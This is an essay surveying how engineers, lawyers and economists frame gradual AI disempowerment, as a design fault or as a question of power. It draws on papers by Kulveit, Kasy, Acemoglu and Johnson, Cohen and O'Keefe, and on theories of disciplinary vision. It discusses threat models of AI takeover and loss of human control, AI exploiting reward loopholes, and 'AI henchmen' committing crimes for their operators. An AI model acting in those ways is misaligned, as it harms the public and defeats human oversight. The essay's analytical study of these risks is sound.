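# How disciplinary training shapes the framing of AI disempowerment: engineers, lawyers and social scientists

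## What does it mean to frame AI disempowerment as a design problem or as a problem of power?

AI disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over the institutions that shape their lives, as artificial intelligence takes over work and decisions that used to be theirs. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm, long pictured this loss as a sudden event in which AI systems seize control. Since 2025, a slower version that requires no rebellion by AI systems has drawn attention under the name gradual disempowerment. Companies, ministries and audiences replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better, and after enough replacements, what most people want has little effect on the economy, culture or the state. The idea has spread beyond the specialist literature, and in October 2026 CBS News covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never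 heard of*, where one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

People who accept that AI disempowerment could happen disagree about what sort of problem it is. Alignment researchers, most of whom studied computer science or engineering, tend to focus on faults in AI systems that better design would remove. Many legal scholars and political economists focus on the companies and governments that own the systems and gain from them. People may see the problem their training equipped them to solve, but that claim needs evidence, and its terms need to be defined first.

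### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version of which appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It starts from the premise that markets, governments and cultures now serve human wants tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A government needs taxpayers with incomes, clerks who process files and soldiers who obey. Because people can withhold what they supply, rulers and employers have had a reason to keep large numbers of them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not they cared about them. No complex society has ever run without human labour, so it is hard to judge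 how much of people's influence depends on it.

AI could remove that support. If machines do the work and the thinking, institutions no longer depend on people's cooperation, and the deliberate controls weaken too. Votes count for less when ministers cannot follow what their own departments do, and consumer choice counts for less when most people have little to spend. Some institutions already reward results that people dislike, and AI may pursue those rewards harder than people did.

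Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Firms with few employees can spend their profits on influencing law and public opinion, looser laws let them automate further, and a culture full of AI-made work changes what people buy and vote for. A healthy state might otherwise correct a failing economy, or public culture a failing state, but if all three weaken for the same reason at the same time, none can repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible, and they class it as an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

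Obedient AI does not prevent any of this. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the co-author David Duvenaud for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described as "slightly counterintuitive" the thesis's claim that humanity might lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully followed the instructions of the groups that operate them. Each group could get what it asked for, but the combined effect could leave most people with no say.

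The closest real-world parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and needs little from its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that a government living on taxes from AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its people. The paper also states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the error matters because Gulf monarchies spend heavily on citizens who have little say in how they are governed. People can have income without influence, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is about influence. The paper proposes that governments tax tokens, the units of text that language models process, before they lose the incentive to do so, but a state that came to depend on such a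 tax would itself be a rentier state.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds an intermediate stage. Before workers compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone, but their output no longer quite reflects the values of the people in them, important economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while humans still have jobs.

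*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. They do, but the argument only requires AI to become a cheaper substitute for most human work, not to improve forever. A harder objection is that somebody will own the shares in the companies that AI runs. Shareholders today seldom understand the daily business of their firms, and the firms still pay them. On this view, a small group of people with enormous power is a much more likely result than a world in which no human has any. A defender can reply that owners who cannot follow what their companies do may hold power only on paper, until a conflict shows whether their orders still count. Nobody has settled this question, and it matters because if a few people end up in charge, others can blame them and bargain with them.

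### What a framing is

Scholars of media and politics use "framing" in a fairly exact sense. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is American news coverage during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

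What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman recalls an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of subjects chose it over a gamble, but 22 percent chose it when they described it as letting 400 people die. The comparison with AI is limited because those two descriptions were equivalent, whereas rival accounts of disempowerment make different claims about causes, and evidence could show one of them to be wrong.

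In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) distinguish identifying a problem and assigning blame from proposing a solution. People can agree on a problem and still disagree about what is to blame. Peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s all opposed the same weapons, but they disagreed bitterly over whether the main cause of the threat was runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, moral decline or the conduct of the superpowers. Benford and Snow also report that a diagnosis tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable, although they say this needs further research.

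A framing is an account of a problem that identifies its cause, who is responsible and what kind of remedy would count. Entman's list also includes a definition of the problem and a moral judgement, but these distinguish the two sides less, since both start from a loss of human influence and think it bad.

### The design framing and the power framing

The design framing takes much of its vocabulary from alignment, the work of making an AI system do what people want. Some authors, including Kulveit and colleagues, also call markets and states aligned when they produce results that people prefer. The power framing draws more on political economy, the study of how economic arrangements and political power shape each other. It also draws on science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how society shapes both.

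The design framing treats disempowerment as a fault in how an AI or social system was specified. On this view, the system pursues a target that only roughly matches what people want, or its overseers measure the wrong thing. Responsibility falls on whoever wrote the specification, whether engineers or officials who set targets. The remedy is a better objective, measurement or mechanism. The framing also covers proposals that don't involve software, such as redesigning elections to reflect voters' wishes more accurately.

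In the power framing, disempowerment results from who owns, controls and profits from AI. Responsibility lies with those who own and command the systems, and with governments that let them keep that position. The remedy has to change rights, ownership or bargaining strength. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) names one such remedy in its title. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) express the complaint behind this framing in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, where they argue that talk of AI as an agent in its own right hides the human decisions behind it and draws attention away from the companies responsible.

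Existing lists of AI risks already separate design problems from problems of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey conducted over several rounds, of 272 experts. One entry in its catalogue covers misaligned behaviour, which humans may introduce during design and development, for instance when a system learns to exploit loopholes in its reward. Another entry, under socioeconomic harm, covers the concentration of power in groups that own or have access to powerful AI.

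In practice, authors mix the two framings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a conflict between an AI's behaviour and human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups often want different things and someone has to choose among them, so the technical definition raises a question of power. The report also defines "passive loss of control" as a result of over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions. This definition fits neither framing well, because it attributes the problem to neither a bad specification nor an owner.

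The remedies one group proposes can also fit both framings. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an STS-inspired analysis of AI risk, describes critics who tie the most urgent risks to power and inequality, and a camp that fears extinction from AI and wants both technical alignment research and global containment. Alignment research belongs to the design framing, but containment restricts who may build what, which is closer to a change in rights.

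People who share a framing can also differ in how worried they are. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of cause and effect. Eight optimistic speakers argued that the danger is human misuse, since AI is a tool without a will of its own. Seven pessimistic speakers feared that a few organisations or states, or a single system, would use concentrated AI power to control whole populations. Both arguments are mostly about what people do with AI, but the speakers drew opposite conclusions about how bad things could get.

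### An invented example: the benefits agency

Imagine a national agency that pays disability and unemployment benefits. It buys AI agents from a single vendor and lets them decide who is eligible. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Waiting times fall. Two years later, the agency lets the vendor's agents decide appeals too, and later still it has them draft the eligibility rules, which a minister signs. The agency pays the vendor for each closed case. The vendor keeps the software and the records, and the experienced caseworkers have left. Refusals rise among people whose illnesses come and go, although no agent has disobeyed an instruction.

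The old arrangement gave claimants some unplanned protection. A caseworker could bend a rule, complain through a union or ring a newspaper. A member of an appeal panel could embarrass the agency, and the officials who drafted the rules heard about it. Claimants can still vote against the minister, but the minister cannot explain why refusals rose. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their larger conclusion requires something similar to happen across many institutions at once.

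| | Design framing | Power framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The agents pursue closed cases, a poor stand-in for correct decisions, and the same errors run through claims, appeals and rules. | One vendor controls a service that claimants cannot leave and that the agency can no longer run itself. |
| **Responsible party** | The vendor's engineers and the officials who wrote the specification. | The vendor's owners and the ministers who gave up public control. |
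| **Remedy** | Reward accuracy, test the agents on difficult cases, and have people check a sample of appeals. | Give claimants a right to a human decision, take the software and records into public ownership, and let claimants' groups bargain over the contract. |

Both framings include human review, but for different reasons. Under the design framing, it catches errors, so there would be little need for it if the agents became perfectly accurate. A right to a human decision would still matter under the power framing even if the agents made no errors, because its purpose is to give the claimant some power over the agency.

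### The claim about training, and its rivals

The claim to test is that disciplinary training causes the two framings. Several theories hold that people who work for years on one kind of problem learn to see new problems as the same kind. The claim is true only if engineers and social scientists frame disempowerment differently and their education causes the difference. A correlation between people's field of study and their framing would show that the groups differ, but not that education is the cause.

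Self-selection could produce the same correlation. Perhaps people who like problems with clean solutions choose engineering, and people who already distrust concentrated power choose law or sociology. In that case the two groups would already differ when they start university. If training is the cause, their views should be fairly similar at the start and diverge as they study.

Political belief might also explain how people frame the problem. Someone who distrusts large companies may blame the vendor's owners whatever they studied. If so, colleagues with the same degree but different politics would interpret the benefits agency case differently. The effects of politics and training are hard to separate, since politics may influence what people study, which may in turn change their politics.

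Financial interest may also shape the framing. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main promoters of catastrophic AI risk are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, and that the alarm serves as marketing, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. This could explain why a company prefers to talk about dangerous systems rather than its ownership of them. It is a weaker explanation for the views of university researchers with nothing to sell, unless grants, consultancies or the hope of a job at one of the companies give them a financial interest too.

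## How do alignment researchers, legal scholars and political economists describe the problem?

If training produces the two framings, engineers and social scientists should at least describe disempowerment differently in print. They do to some extent, mainly in whom they hold responsible. They differ less over remedies, and they share more vocabulary than one might expect, with economists now writing about aligning AI and alignment researchers about taxing it.

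### Kulveit and colleagues

Jan Kulveit was a physicist before he turned to AI, and his co-authors David Krueger and David Duvenaud are machine-learning academics. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, explicitly extends the word "alignment" from AI to societal systems in a footnote, which applies the language of design to institutions that nobody designed as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient to solve the problem, and they call for work from economics, political science and sociology.

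They do approach the problem as engineers, in that they want to measure it. For the economy, they would track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision, as well as labour's share of national income. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content comes from AI and how many people form close relationships with it. For the state, they propose measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, along with the complexity of legislation, on the theory that people cannot control laws they cannot understand. They concede that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its members. Most of these measures compare people with AI, so a company in which one founder made every decision would count as entirely under human control.

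Measurement is one of four kinds of intervention they consider. Another is to stop AI systems from gaining too much influence, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI-generated revenue to support people and their participation in important sectors. They would also strengthen human influence directly, with faster and more representative democratic processes and with AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. Finally, they want research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation where people and machines interact.

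Restrictions on ownership and taxes on AI revenue belong to the power framing, because they change what people may own and keep. AI delegates and ecosystem alignment are closer to the design framing. The proposed cause is also hard to assign to one framing. On this account, people lose influence because employers and governments no longer need what they have to offer, which is a loss of bargaining strength. A political economist could have given the same explanation, but would probably have added someone to blame. Kulveit and colleagues trace the risk to "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and the decision-makers in their scenarios are mostly responding to competition.

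### Design language for institutions

The later paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart of the kind that safety engineers use to trace a hazard to a harm. In the flowchart, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces human labour, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper classes the risk as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents contributing to it. Because no single system causes the harm, most of the work of managing it falls outside the laboratory, in deciding how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. This engineering method leads to something like welfare policy, and it narrows the problem from people losing influence to people losing income.

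*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies design language more thoroughly. In software, a "stack" is the set of layers that make up a working system, and the paper extends the word to companies, markets and states. Its more than thirty authors include Duvenaud as well as philosophers, psychologists and economists. In its main example, a social media user wants meaningful connection, but each layer loses some information about what the user wanted: the recommendation software measures only engagement, the company counts daily active users, and the market responds to quarterly revenue.

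Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how economists and AI researchers represent what people want. A preference ordering records that someone chose one thing over another but not why, so an hour of compulsive scrolling looks the same as an hour the user was glad to have spent. Written principles, such as the constitutions that some developers give their models, contain reasons but don't specify what a value is or how to reason from one value to another. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which would record what justifies a value and how it relates to others. These models would restrict what can count as a value, much as a programming language restricts what counts as valid code, without dictating which values people should hold. The researchers hope to use them in AI assistants, negotiations, markets and regulation, though they acknowledge that the approach is still mostly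 theoretical.

Better information helps only if the people receiving it want to act on it. A platform that earns money from compulsive scrolling could learn exactly what its users value and leave the feed as it is. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that companies and governments have learned to exploit people under the guise of serving their preferences. Their remedy is still a better representation of values, but a company would need a reason to adopt it.

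### Who chooses the objective?

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, starts from much the same technical picture but reaches a different conclusion. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) restates the argument of his 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction*. Following computer science textbooks, he defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. Kasy thinks the many criticisms of AI systems for doing this badly, or for measuring the wrong thing, usually miss the point. If an employer uses software to reject applicants who are likely to join a union, and the software predicts well, it has done what the employer wanted. Improving it would only make things worse for the applicants.

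People want different things, so somebody has to choose the objective. Kasy argues that in practice the choice falls to whoever controls the inputs, which are data, computing power, expertise and energy. He calls these the means of prediction, after Marx's means of production.

He then explains why so few organisations control them. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind estimated how a language model's prediction error depends on its size and its training data. Their formula has this form:

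L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the error, N is the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable values that training sets), and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because language is partly unpredictable. Making the model ten times larger removes slightly more than half of the middle term, and using ten times as much text removes slightly less than half of the last one. The returns diminish, but companies could predict them, and those able to raise billions of dollars kept spending. Kasy argues that the race made it impossible for non-commercial organisations to compete and pushed out much academic research.

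Kasy thinks privacy law does not solve this. The European Union's data protection rules let individuals decide whether to share information about themselves. But suppose an insurer learns from volunteers' medical records how to predict a disease from publicly available facts. Even if a technique called differential privacy stops anyone from working out whether a particular person's record was in the data, the insurer can still refuse cover to everybody who fits the pattern, including people who shared nothing. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Kasy adds that people often have little choice about sharing, because they cannot leave a platform when everyone they know is on it. He considers this an artificial monopoly. Social networks could connect with one another, much as telephone companies connect calls to one another's customers.

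Kasy proposes giving the people whom AI affects a say in its objectives. This could work through panels chosen by lot, like juries, or through "liquid democracy", in which people either vote on a question themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. He does not expect AI companies to lead the change. In slides for the book, he asks who could align AI's objectives with social welfare, notes that the need for profit constrains the companies, and turns to other groups, including gig workers.

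Apart from the title, much of this could appear in an alignment paper, since Kasy writes about optimisation and about "aligning the objectives of AI with those of society at large". He differs from Kulveit and colleagues over who is in conflict with whom. He thinks the important conflicts are between people, and that both AI's enthusiasts and those who fear extinction are wrong to concentrate on conflict between humans and machines. His worst case is a society ruled by AI systems that serve a small oligarchy. The oligarchs would still get what they want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that even oligarchs might lose control.

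### Who directs technology?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are more interested in which technologies companies choose to develop. Their paper *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) distinguishes average productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers, from marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. A machine that does people's work can raise average productivity while lowering marginal productivity, which is what gives a firm a reason to hire.

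Their main case is the British handloom weaver. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines produced cheap yarn, which created well-paid work for handloom weavers. Then factories adopted the power loom, and weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Economic historians disagree about wages across Britain in these decades, but they agree that weavers' wages collapsed.

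The weavers lost control over their work as well as pay. At home they had largely decided when and how hard to work, but in the mills the owners decided, and they replaced skilled men with women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Fewer than a tenth of men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain as a group. Factory owners also informally agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local employer.

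Acemoglu and Johnson call what happened to the weavers "disempowerment", and the mechanism resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. In both accounts, people lose influence when machines take over work that others had needed from them. But the weavers' case involved identifiable owners, and conditions later improved. From about 1850, new technologies created new tasks for workers, while unions and wider voting rights helped them claim a share of the profits. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the direction of technology is a choice, which depends on incentives and on the political and bargaining strength of the people affected.

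The same choice exists with AI, they argue. It could supply a nurse or an electrician with expert information, or it could replace workers and watch those who remain. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, think that the industry's ambition to match human abilities pushes it towards replacement. They want governments to:

- give consumers clear ownership of their data, tax digital advertising and encourage more competition
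- tax labour and software at the same marginal rate, because many countries now tax firms more heavily for hiring than for automating
- give workers a voice in how AI develops, and restrict untested systems in hiring, firing and surveillance
- fund research on AI that works alongside people
- build up AI expertise within government.

Giving workers a voice is a remedy that comes from treating AI as a question of power. The tax proposals are ordinary economics, since they correct an incentive and let firms respond. The proposal on data conflicts with Kasy, who calls individual property rights in data "toothless" for dealing with AI's harms, so two accounts that both treat AI as a question of power can still recommend incompatible policies.

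Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* describes the attention to power in *Power and Progress* as rare for economists. Much of Acemoglu and Johnson's argument rests on this 2023 book, which defines power very broadly as the ability of a person or group to achieve its objectives. A critical review from the Cato Institute notes that the book extends Lord Acton's warning about power and corruption to the power to persuade. In his *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith also objected that the book treats persuasion in an open democracy as a threat, and he found little support for its claim that society can steer entrepreneurs towards technology that helps workers.

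*Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), a reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, linked Smith's bewilderment to a general obliviousness among economists about this kind of power. That is a claim about training, but Acemoglu and Johnson have doctorates in economics, as Smith does, so a different degree does not explain why they noticed power in the factory.

### Where does an owner's control come from?

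Legal scholars tend to ask what gives an owner power. Katharina Pistor of Columbia Law School answers that the law does. In *Capital's global rule*, she writes that capital "is coded in law" and that owners depend on the state's institutions to recognise and enforce their claims. *Reforming the Law of Capitalism with Katharina Pistor*, an ECGI podcast episode about her work, presents inequality and stagnant wages as consequences of contract, property and corporate law, which reformers overlook when they turn to public regulation. In the invented benefits agency, this approach would focus on the procurement contract. The vendor keeps the software and the records because the contract lets it, and a minister could have signed a different one.

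Pistor's theory is about capital in general, and she applies it fairly loosely to AI. In *Outsourcing our future to for-profit AI*, she objects to entrusting the future to companies whose purpose is to maximise shareholder value. She says the argument for leaving AI alone, that nobody knows enough about future damage, resembles the one oil companies once made about the climate.

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, deals with AI more directly. Her *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) describes oligarchy as extreme wealth that people use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. Many technology founders have secured this advantage with dual-class shares, which carry different numbers of votes, so a founder can sell most of a company's equity and still control more than half of the votes. Corporate lawyers developed the structure for closely held firms in specialised industries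 such as publishing. In the 1980s companies used it to resist hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology startups adopted it to keep their founders in charge. Google, Facebook and Palantir have remained under their founders' control.

Governments and scientists also rely on these companies for computing and data storage, which makes the companies harder to regulate. Cohen describes AI as removing human judgment from policing and public administration, which is close to gradual disempowerment. But she treats the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, as one project among several through which a few men hope to "define a human future that they alone determine". She is less concerned with whether they can build it. She mentions AI safety only in a short parenthesis, as the view of a competing school of thought in the same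 circles. Another legal scholar, Cofone (2026), reviews her article in *Tech Elites Don’t Just Evade the State, They Change It* and concludes that debates about "AI safety" alone will keep missing the central issue.

Share structure explains less about OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have arrangements meant to put a public mission ahead of profit. Legal scholars disagree about whether these arrangements protect the mission too much or too little. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), worry about investors, because both companies raise billions of dollars and then allow "self-appointed individuals" to decide how much profit to sacrifice for the good of humanity. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that both companies will drift towards maximising profit, because "superstakeholders" with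 large claims on future earnings will push them that way.

Both sides agree that corporate law matters a great deal. Gadinis (2026), for example, points out in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that when OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman fell out over how to build AI, they took their dispute to court as a matter of charitable purpose and corporate control, rather than to Congress.

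Few of these writers set out to explain gradual disempowerment. Pistor writes about capital, Cohen mainly about platforms and their owners, and Acemoglu and Johnson about work. Kasy writes about AI, but in a broad sense that includes targeted advertising and predictive policing, and his argument about data would also apply to much of ordinary statistics. These writers therefore seem to differ from Kulveit and colleagues partly because they write about different subjects. A lawyer writing about Mark Zuckerberg's voting rights might well give a different account if asked specifically how people could lose influence to machines.

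### Authors who cross the divide

Shared words can make the two groups look closer than they are. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes AI safety as a "boundary object", an STS term for something that different communities can use together without agreeing on exactly what it is. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under safety, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, was mostly about mass casualties and severe financial damage, so an AI model could satisfy either document and fail the other. The meaning of "alignment" now varies in a similar way. Kasy uses it to mean handing control of AI's objectives to the people they affect, while an engineer who wants a model to follow instructions means something much narrower.

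Some authors' arguments, however, cross disciplinary lines. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people in charge of them order otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their principals and willing to commit crimes for them. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer face that obstacle. This concern about power overlaps with what Kulveit and colleagues say about governments that no longer need people's cooperation, but O'Keefe and his colleagues want to build the remedy into the AI agents themselves.

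Noam Kolt, another legal scholar, borrows from the law of agency in *Governing AI Agents*, but alignment researchers would find most of his account familiar. Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and company directors, and economists study the same relationship as the principal–agent problem. The problem arises because the agent usually knows more than the person it serves and may have other aims. Kolt doubts that the usual solutions, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very quickly and whose decisions are hard to interpret. He calls for new technical infrastructure as well as new legal rules.

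Economists can also discuss AI while saying very little about who controls it. Kulveit and colleagues say their argument generalises earlier work, including a 2018 study by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI and inequality. Korinek and Stiglitz ask when technological progress can leave everybody better off, and much of their answer depends on how cheaply governments can redistribute the gains. In these terms, a worker who loses a job to AI is someone the winners have not compensated.

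Some computer scientists have adopted the framing of the social sciences. In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri urged colleagues to stop asking whether AI is good or fair and to ask how it shifts power. The computer scientist Sasha Luccioni, writing with Travis LaCroix, criticised talk of AI as an independent agent. Nicholas Vincent, also a computer scientist, was the lead author of the 2025 proposal for collective bargaining in the information economy, which would let people who produce valuable information negotiate as a group with AI companies.

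| Authors | Training | Main subject | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Physics, machine learning and other fields | Loss of human influence to AI | Design vocabulary, with remedies from both framings |
| Edelman and colleagues | Mixed, including computer science and philosophy | AI and institutions | Design |
| Kasy | Economics | Control of AI's objectives | Power, in the language of optimisation |
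| Acemoglu and Johnson | Economics | Automation and work | Power, with some incentive-based remedies |
| Pistor | Law | Capital | Power |
| Cohen | Law | Technology companies and their owners | Power |
| Fried and Reiter | Law | Control of OpenAI and Anthropic | Power, with concern for investors |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Law | AI agents | Design, to prevent abuses of power |
| Kolt | Law | AI agents | Mostly design |
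| Korinek and Stiglitz | Economics | AI and inequality | Efficiency and redistribution |
| Kalluri | Computer science | The aims of AI research | Power |

The disciplines differ most clearly over responsibility. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that drift as they respond to incentives, while Kasy, Cohen, and Acemoglu and Johnson describe people who make choices and profit from them. Their proposed remedies fit this division poorly, because Kulveit and colleagues would tax AI and restrict what it can own, and several of the economists would adjust incentives.

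It is even weaker as a rule about disciplines, because there are lawyers and computer scientists on both sides. A handful of prominent texts cannot show how common each view is within a field, and the exceptions may be rare. But the exceptions do suggest that a person's surroundings can matter as well as their degree. For example, O'Keefe, who trained as a lawyer and wants to build obedience to the law into machines, used to work at OpenAI.

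## How does a discipline shape what its members see as a problem?

Some of the main theories of how disciplines shape their members attribute this influence to a person's favourite tools or the worked examples they studied as a student, and others to the equipment and colleagues around them at work. The theories therefore disagree about what should happen when a lawyer goes to work for an AI company. None of them claims that a degree fixes for life how someone sees a problem, which would make a lawyer who wants to build obedience into machines hard to explain. The original theories do not address AI disempowerment, so applying them to it takes some guesswork.

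### The law of the instrument

The best-known theory is the law of the instrument, which the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). "Give a small boy a hammer," he wrote, "and he will find that everything he encounters needs pounding." Kaplan thought that scientists, similarly, tend to formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they happen to be good at.

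Two years later, in *The Psychology of Science*, the psychologist Abraham Maslow added the nail to the comparison. After describing an automatic car wash that cleaned cars well but washed anything else that got into it as if it were a car, he wrote, "It is tempting, if the only tool you have is a hammer ..." The popular wording, in which everything looks like a nail, is a paraphrase.

People credit the saying to both Kaplan and Maslow, and perhaps neither invented it. Kaplan had already used it in a speech to educational researchers in February 1962. Goranson (2007), in *Maslow's great quotation*, searched Maslow's book for a sign that he was quoting somebody and found none. But a London magazine had printed a similar remark in 1868, that a boy with a hammer and chisel will hack at the doorposts until someone teaches him a better use for the tools.

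People skilled in a particular method tend to notice the features of a problem that the method can work on, and then describe the problem in terms of those features. Kaplan considered this a trait of individuals. People who quote his law of the instrument usually leave out the sentence before the hammer, in which he adds this trait to the social pressure that a scientific community puts on its members. He thought of each community as a small society with its own means of control. A young researcher might therefore pick a familiar method because nothing else comes to mind, or because colleagues would not respect anything else. A course in a different method could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

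### Trained incapacity

Giving the boy with the hammer a saw as well would help him, but trained incapacity is harder to cure because the skill itself causes the blindness. The economist Thorstein Veblen used the idea in *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914) to criticise businesspeople, who he thought had spent so long valuing things by price and profit that they could no longer appreciate industrial technique. He thought much better of engineers, and later imagined them running industry instead.

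Kenneth Burke, a literary critic, took up the phrase "trained incapacity" in *Permanence and Change* (1935) and illustrated it with chickens. If a farmer teaches them that a bell means food, and one day rings it to gather them for punishment, they will still come running. They learned their lesson well, but the farmer has changed what the bell means. Kaplan also adopted the phrase, and thought that the better people know how to do something, the harder they find it to learn to do it another way.

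This theory suggests looking for a mismatch between the conditions in which people trained and those in which they now work. Someone who trains AI models learns that bad behaviour often comes from a badly chosen objective. That lesson is useful for models but may mislead them when they apply it to a ministry, where officials can know exactly what the public wants and have reasons not to provide it. Unlike the law of the instrument, the theory also predicts that experience should make people worse at unfamiliar problems that resemble familiar ones, so senior researchers should miss more than students do.

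### Exemplars

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, thought that students learn a science mainly from solved problems, which he called exemplars in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Physics students often say they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises. Kuhn argued that they know the law but cannot yet see how a new situation resembles a problem they have already solved. They learn to see this by working through examples such as a falling stone, a pendulum and a vibrating spring.

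Professionals also approach new problems by seeing them as like ones already solved. In Kuhn's example, Galileo studied a ball that rolls down one slope and up another, and learned to see it as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real pendulum, with its weight spread along its length, as a collection of Galileo's simple ones. Daniel Bernoulli later worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by seeing the water as like Huygens's pendulum.

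People who learned from different exemplars can disagree about a case even when they know the same facts. Kuhn tells of someone who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said it was, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, but the physicist said it was not, because it does not give off the spectrum of a molecule.

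Exemplars also affect which problems a field takes on. Kuhn thought scientists prefer problems they can expect to solve, and that this can cut them off from socially important ones that do not take the form of a puzzle. The gradual loss of human influence is not obviously a puzzle, but a badly specified reward is one, which might be a reason for alignment researchers to start there.

Kuhn's theory of paradigms was about the natural sciences. He arrived at it partly through a year among social scientists, who disagreed about what counted as a legitimate problem. Law students study leading cases that are much like Kuhn's exemplars, but applying his theory to law extends it.

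### Professional vision

Seeing that two problems are alike depends on noticing the right features. In *Professional Vision*, the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin (1994) describes how archaeologists he filmed at a field school in the United States taught students to do this. The students fill in a form about the dirt's colour, consistency and texture, and even taste the dirt to judge how sandy it is. To record the colour, they wet a sample and compare it with a standard chart of colour patches. Students disagree about the same sample because the patches are glossy, the dirt is not, and many samples fall between two colours. The finished form shows only one answer and doesn't record the disagreement.

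Goodwin calls this coding. He also describes the making of maps and diagrams, and highlighting, as when an archaeologist uses a trowel to outline the faint stain left by a wooden post. In one scene, a professor asks a student to measure the ground surface for a map, then corrects her before she has read out a number because the tape measure is in the wrong place. The student knows what "a change in slope" means but cannot yet pick one out in this hole. A farmer looking at the same ground would be thinking about crops. In *Professional vision*, Nishizaka (2024) takes Goodwin's general point to be that no vision is neutral.

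Goodwin's other case is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers for beating Rodney King, a black motorist. The prosecutors thought a bystander's video of the beating needed no explanation, but the defence called police experts to explain it. One of them divided the beating into ten separate uses of force, each with its own escalation, de-escalation and pause for assessment. Under this scheme, the officers could hit King again whenever he seemed aggressive. Sergeant Charles Duke pointed at the screen and testified that King's buttocks had "started to rise", which he coded as the beginning of aggression. Jurors who accepted the scheme studied King's movements and paid less attention to the officers. The jury convicted none of the officers, although a federal jury later convicted two.

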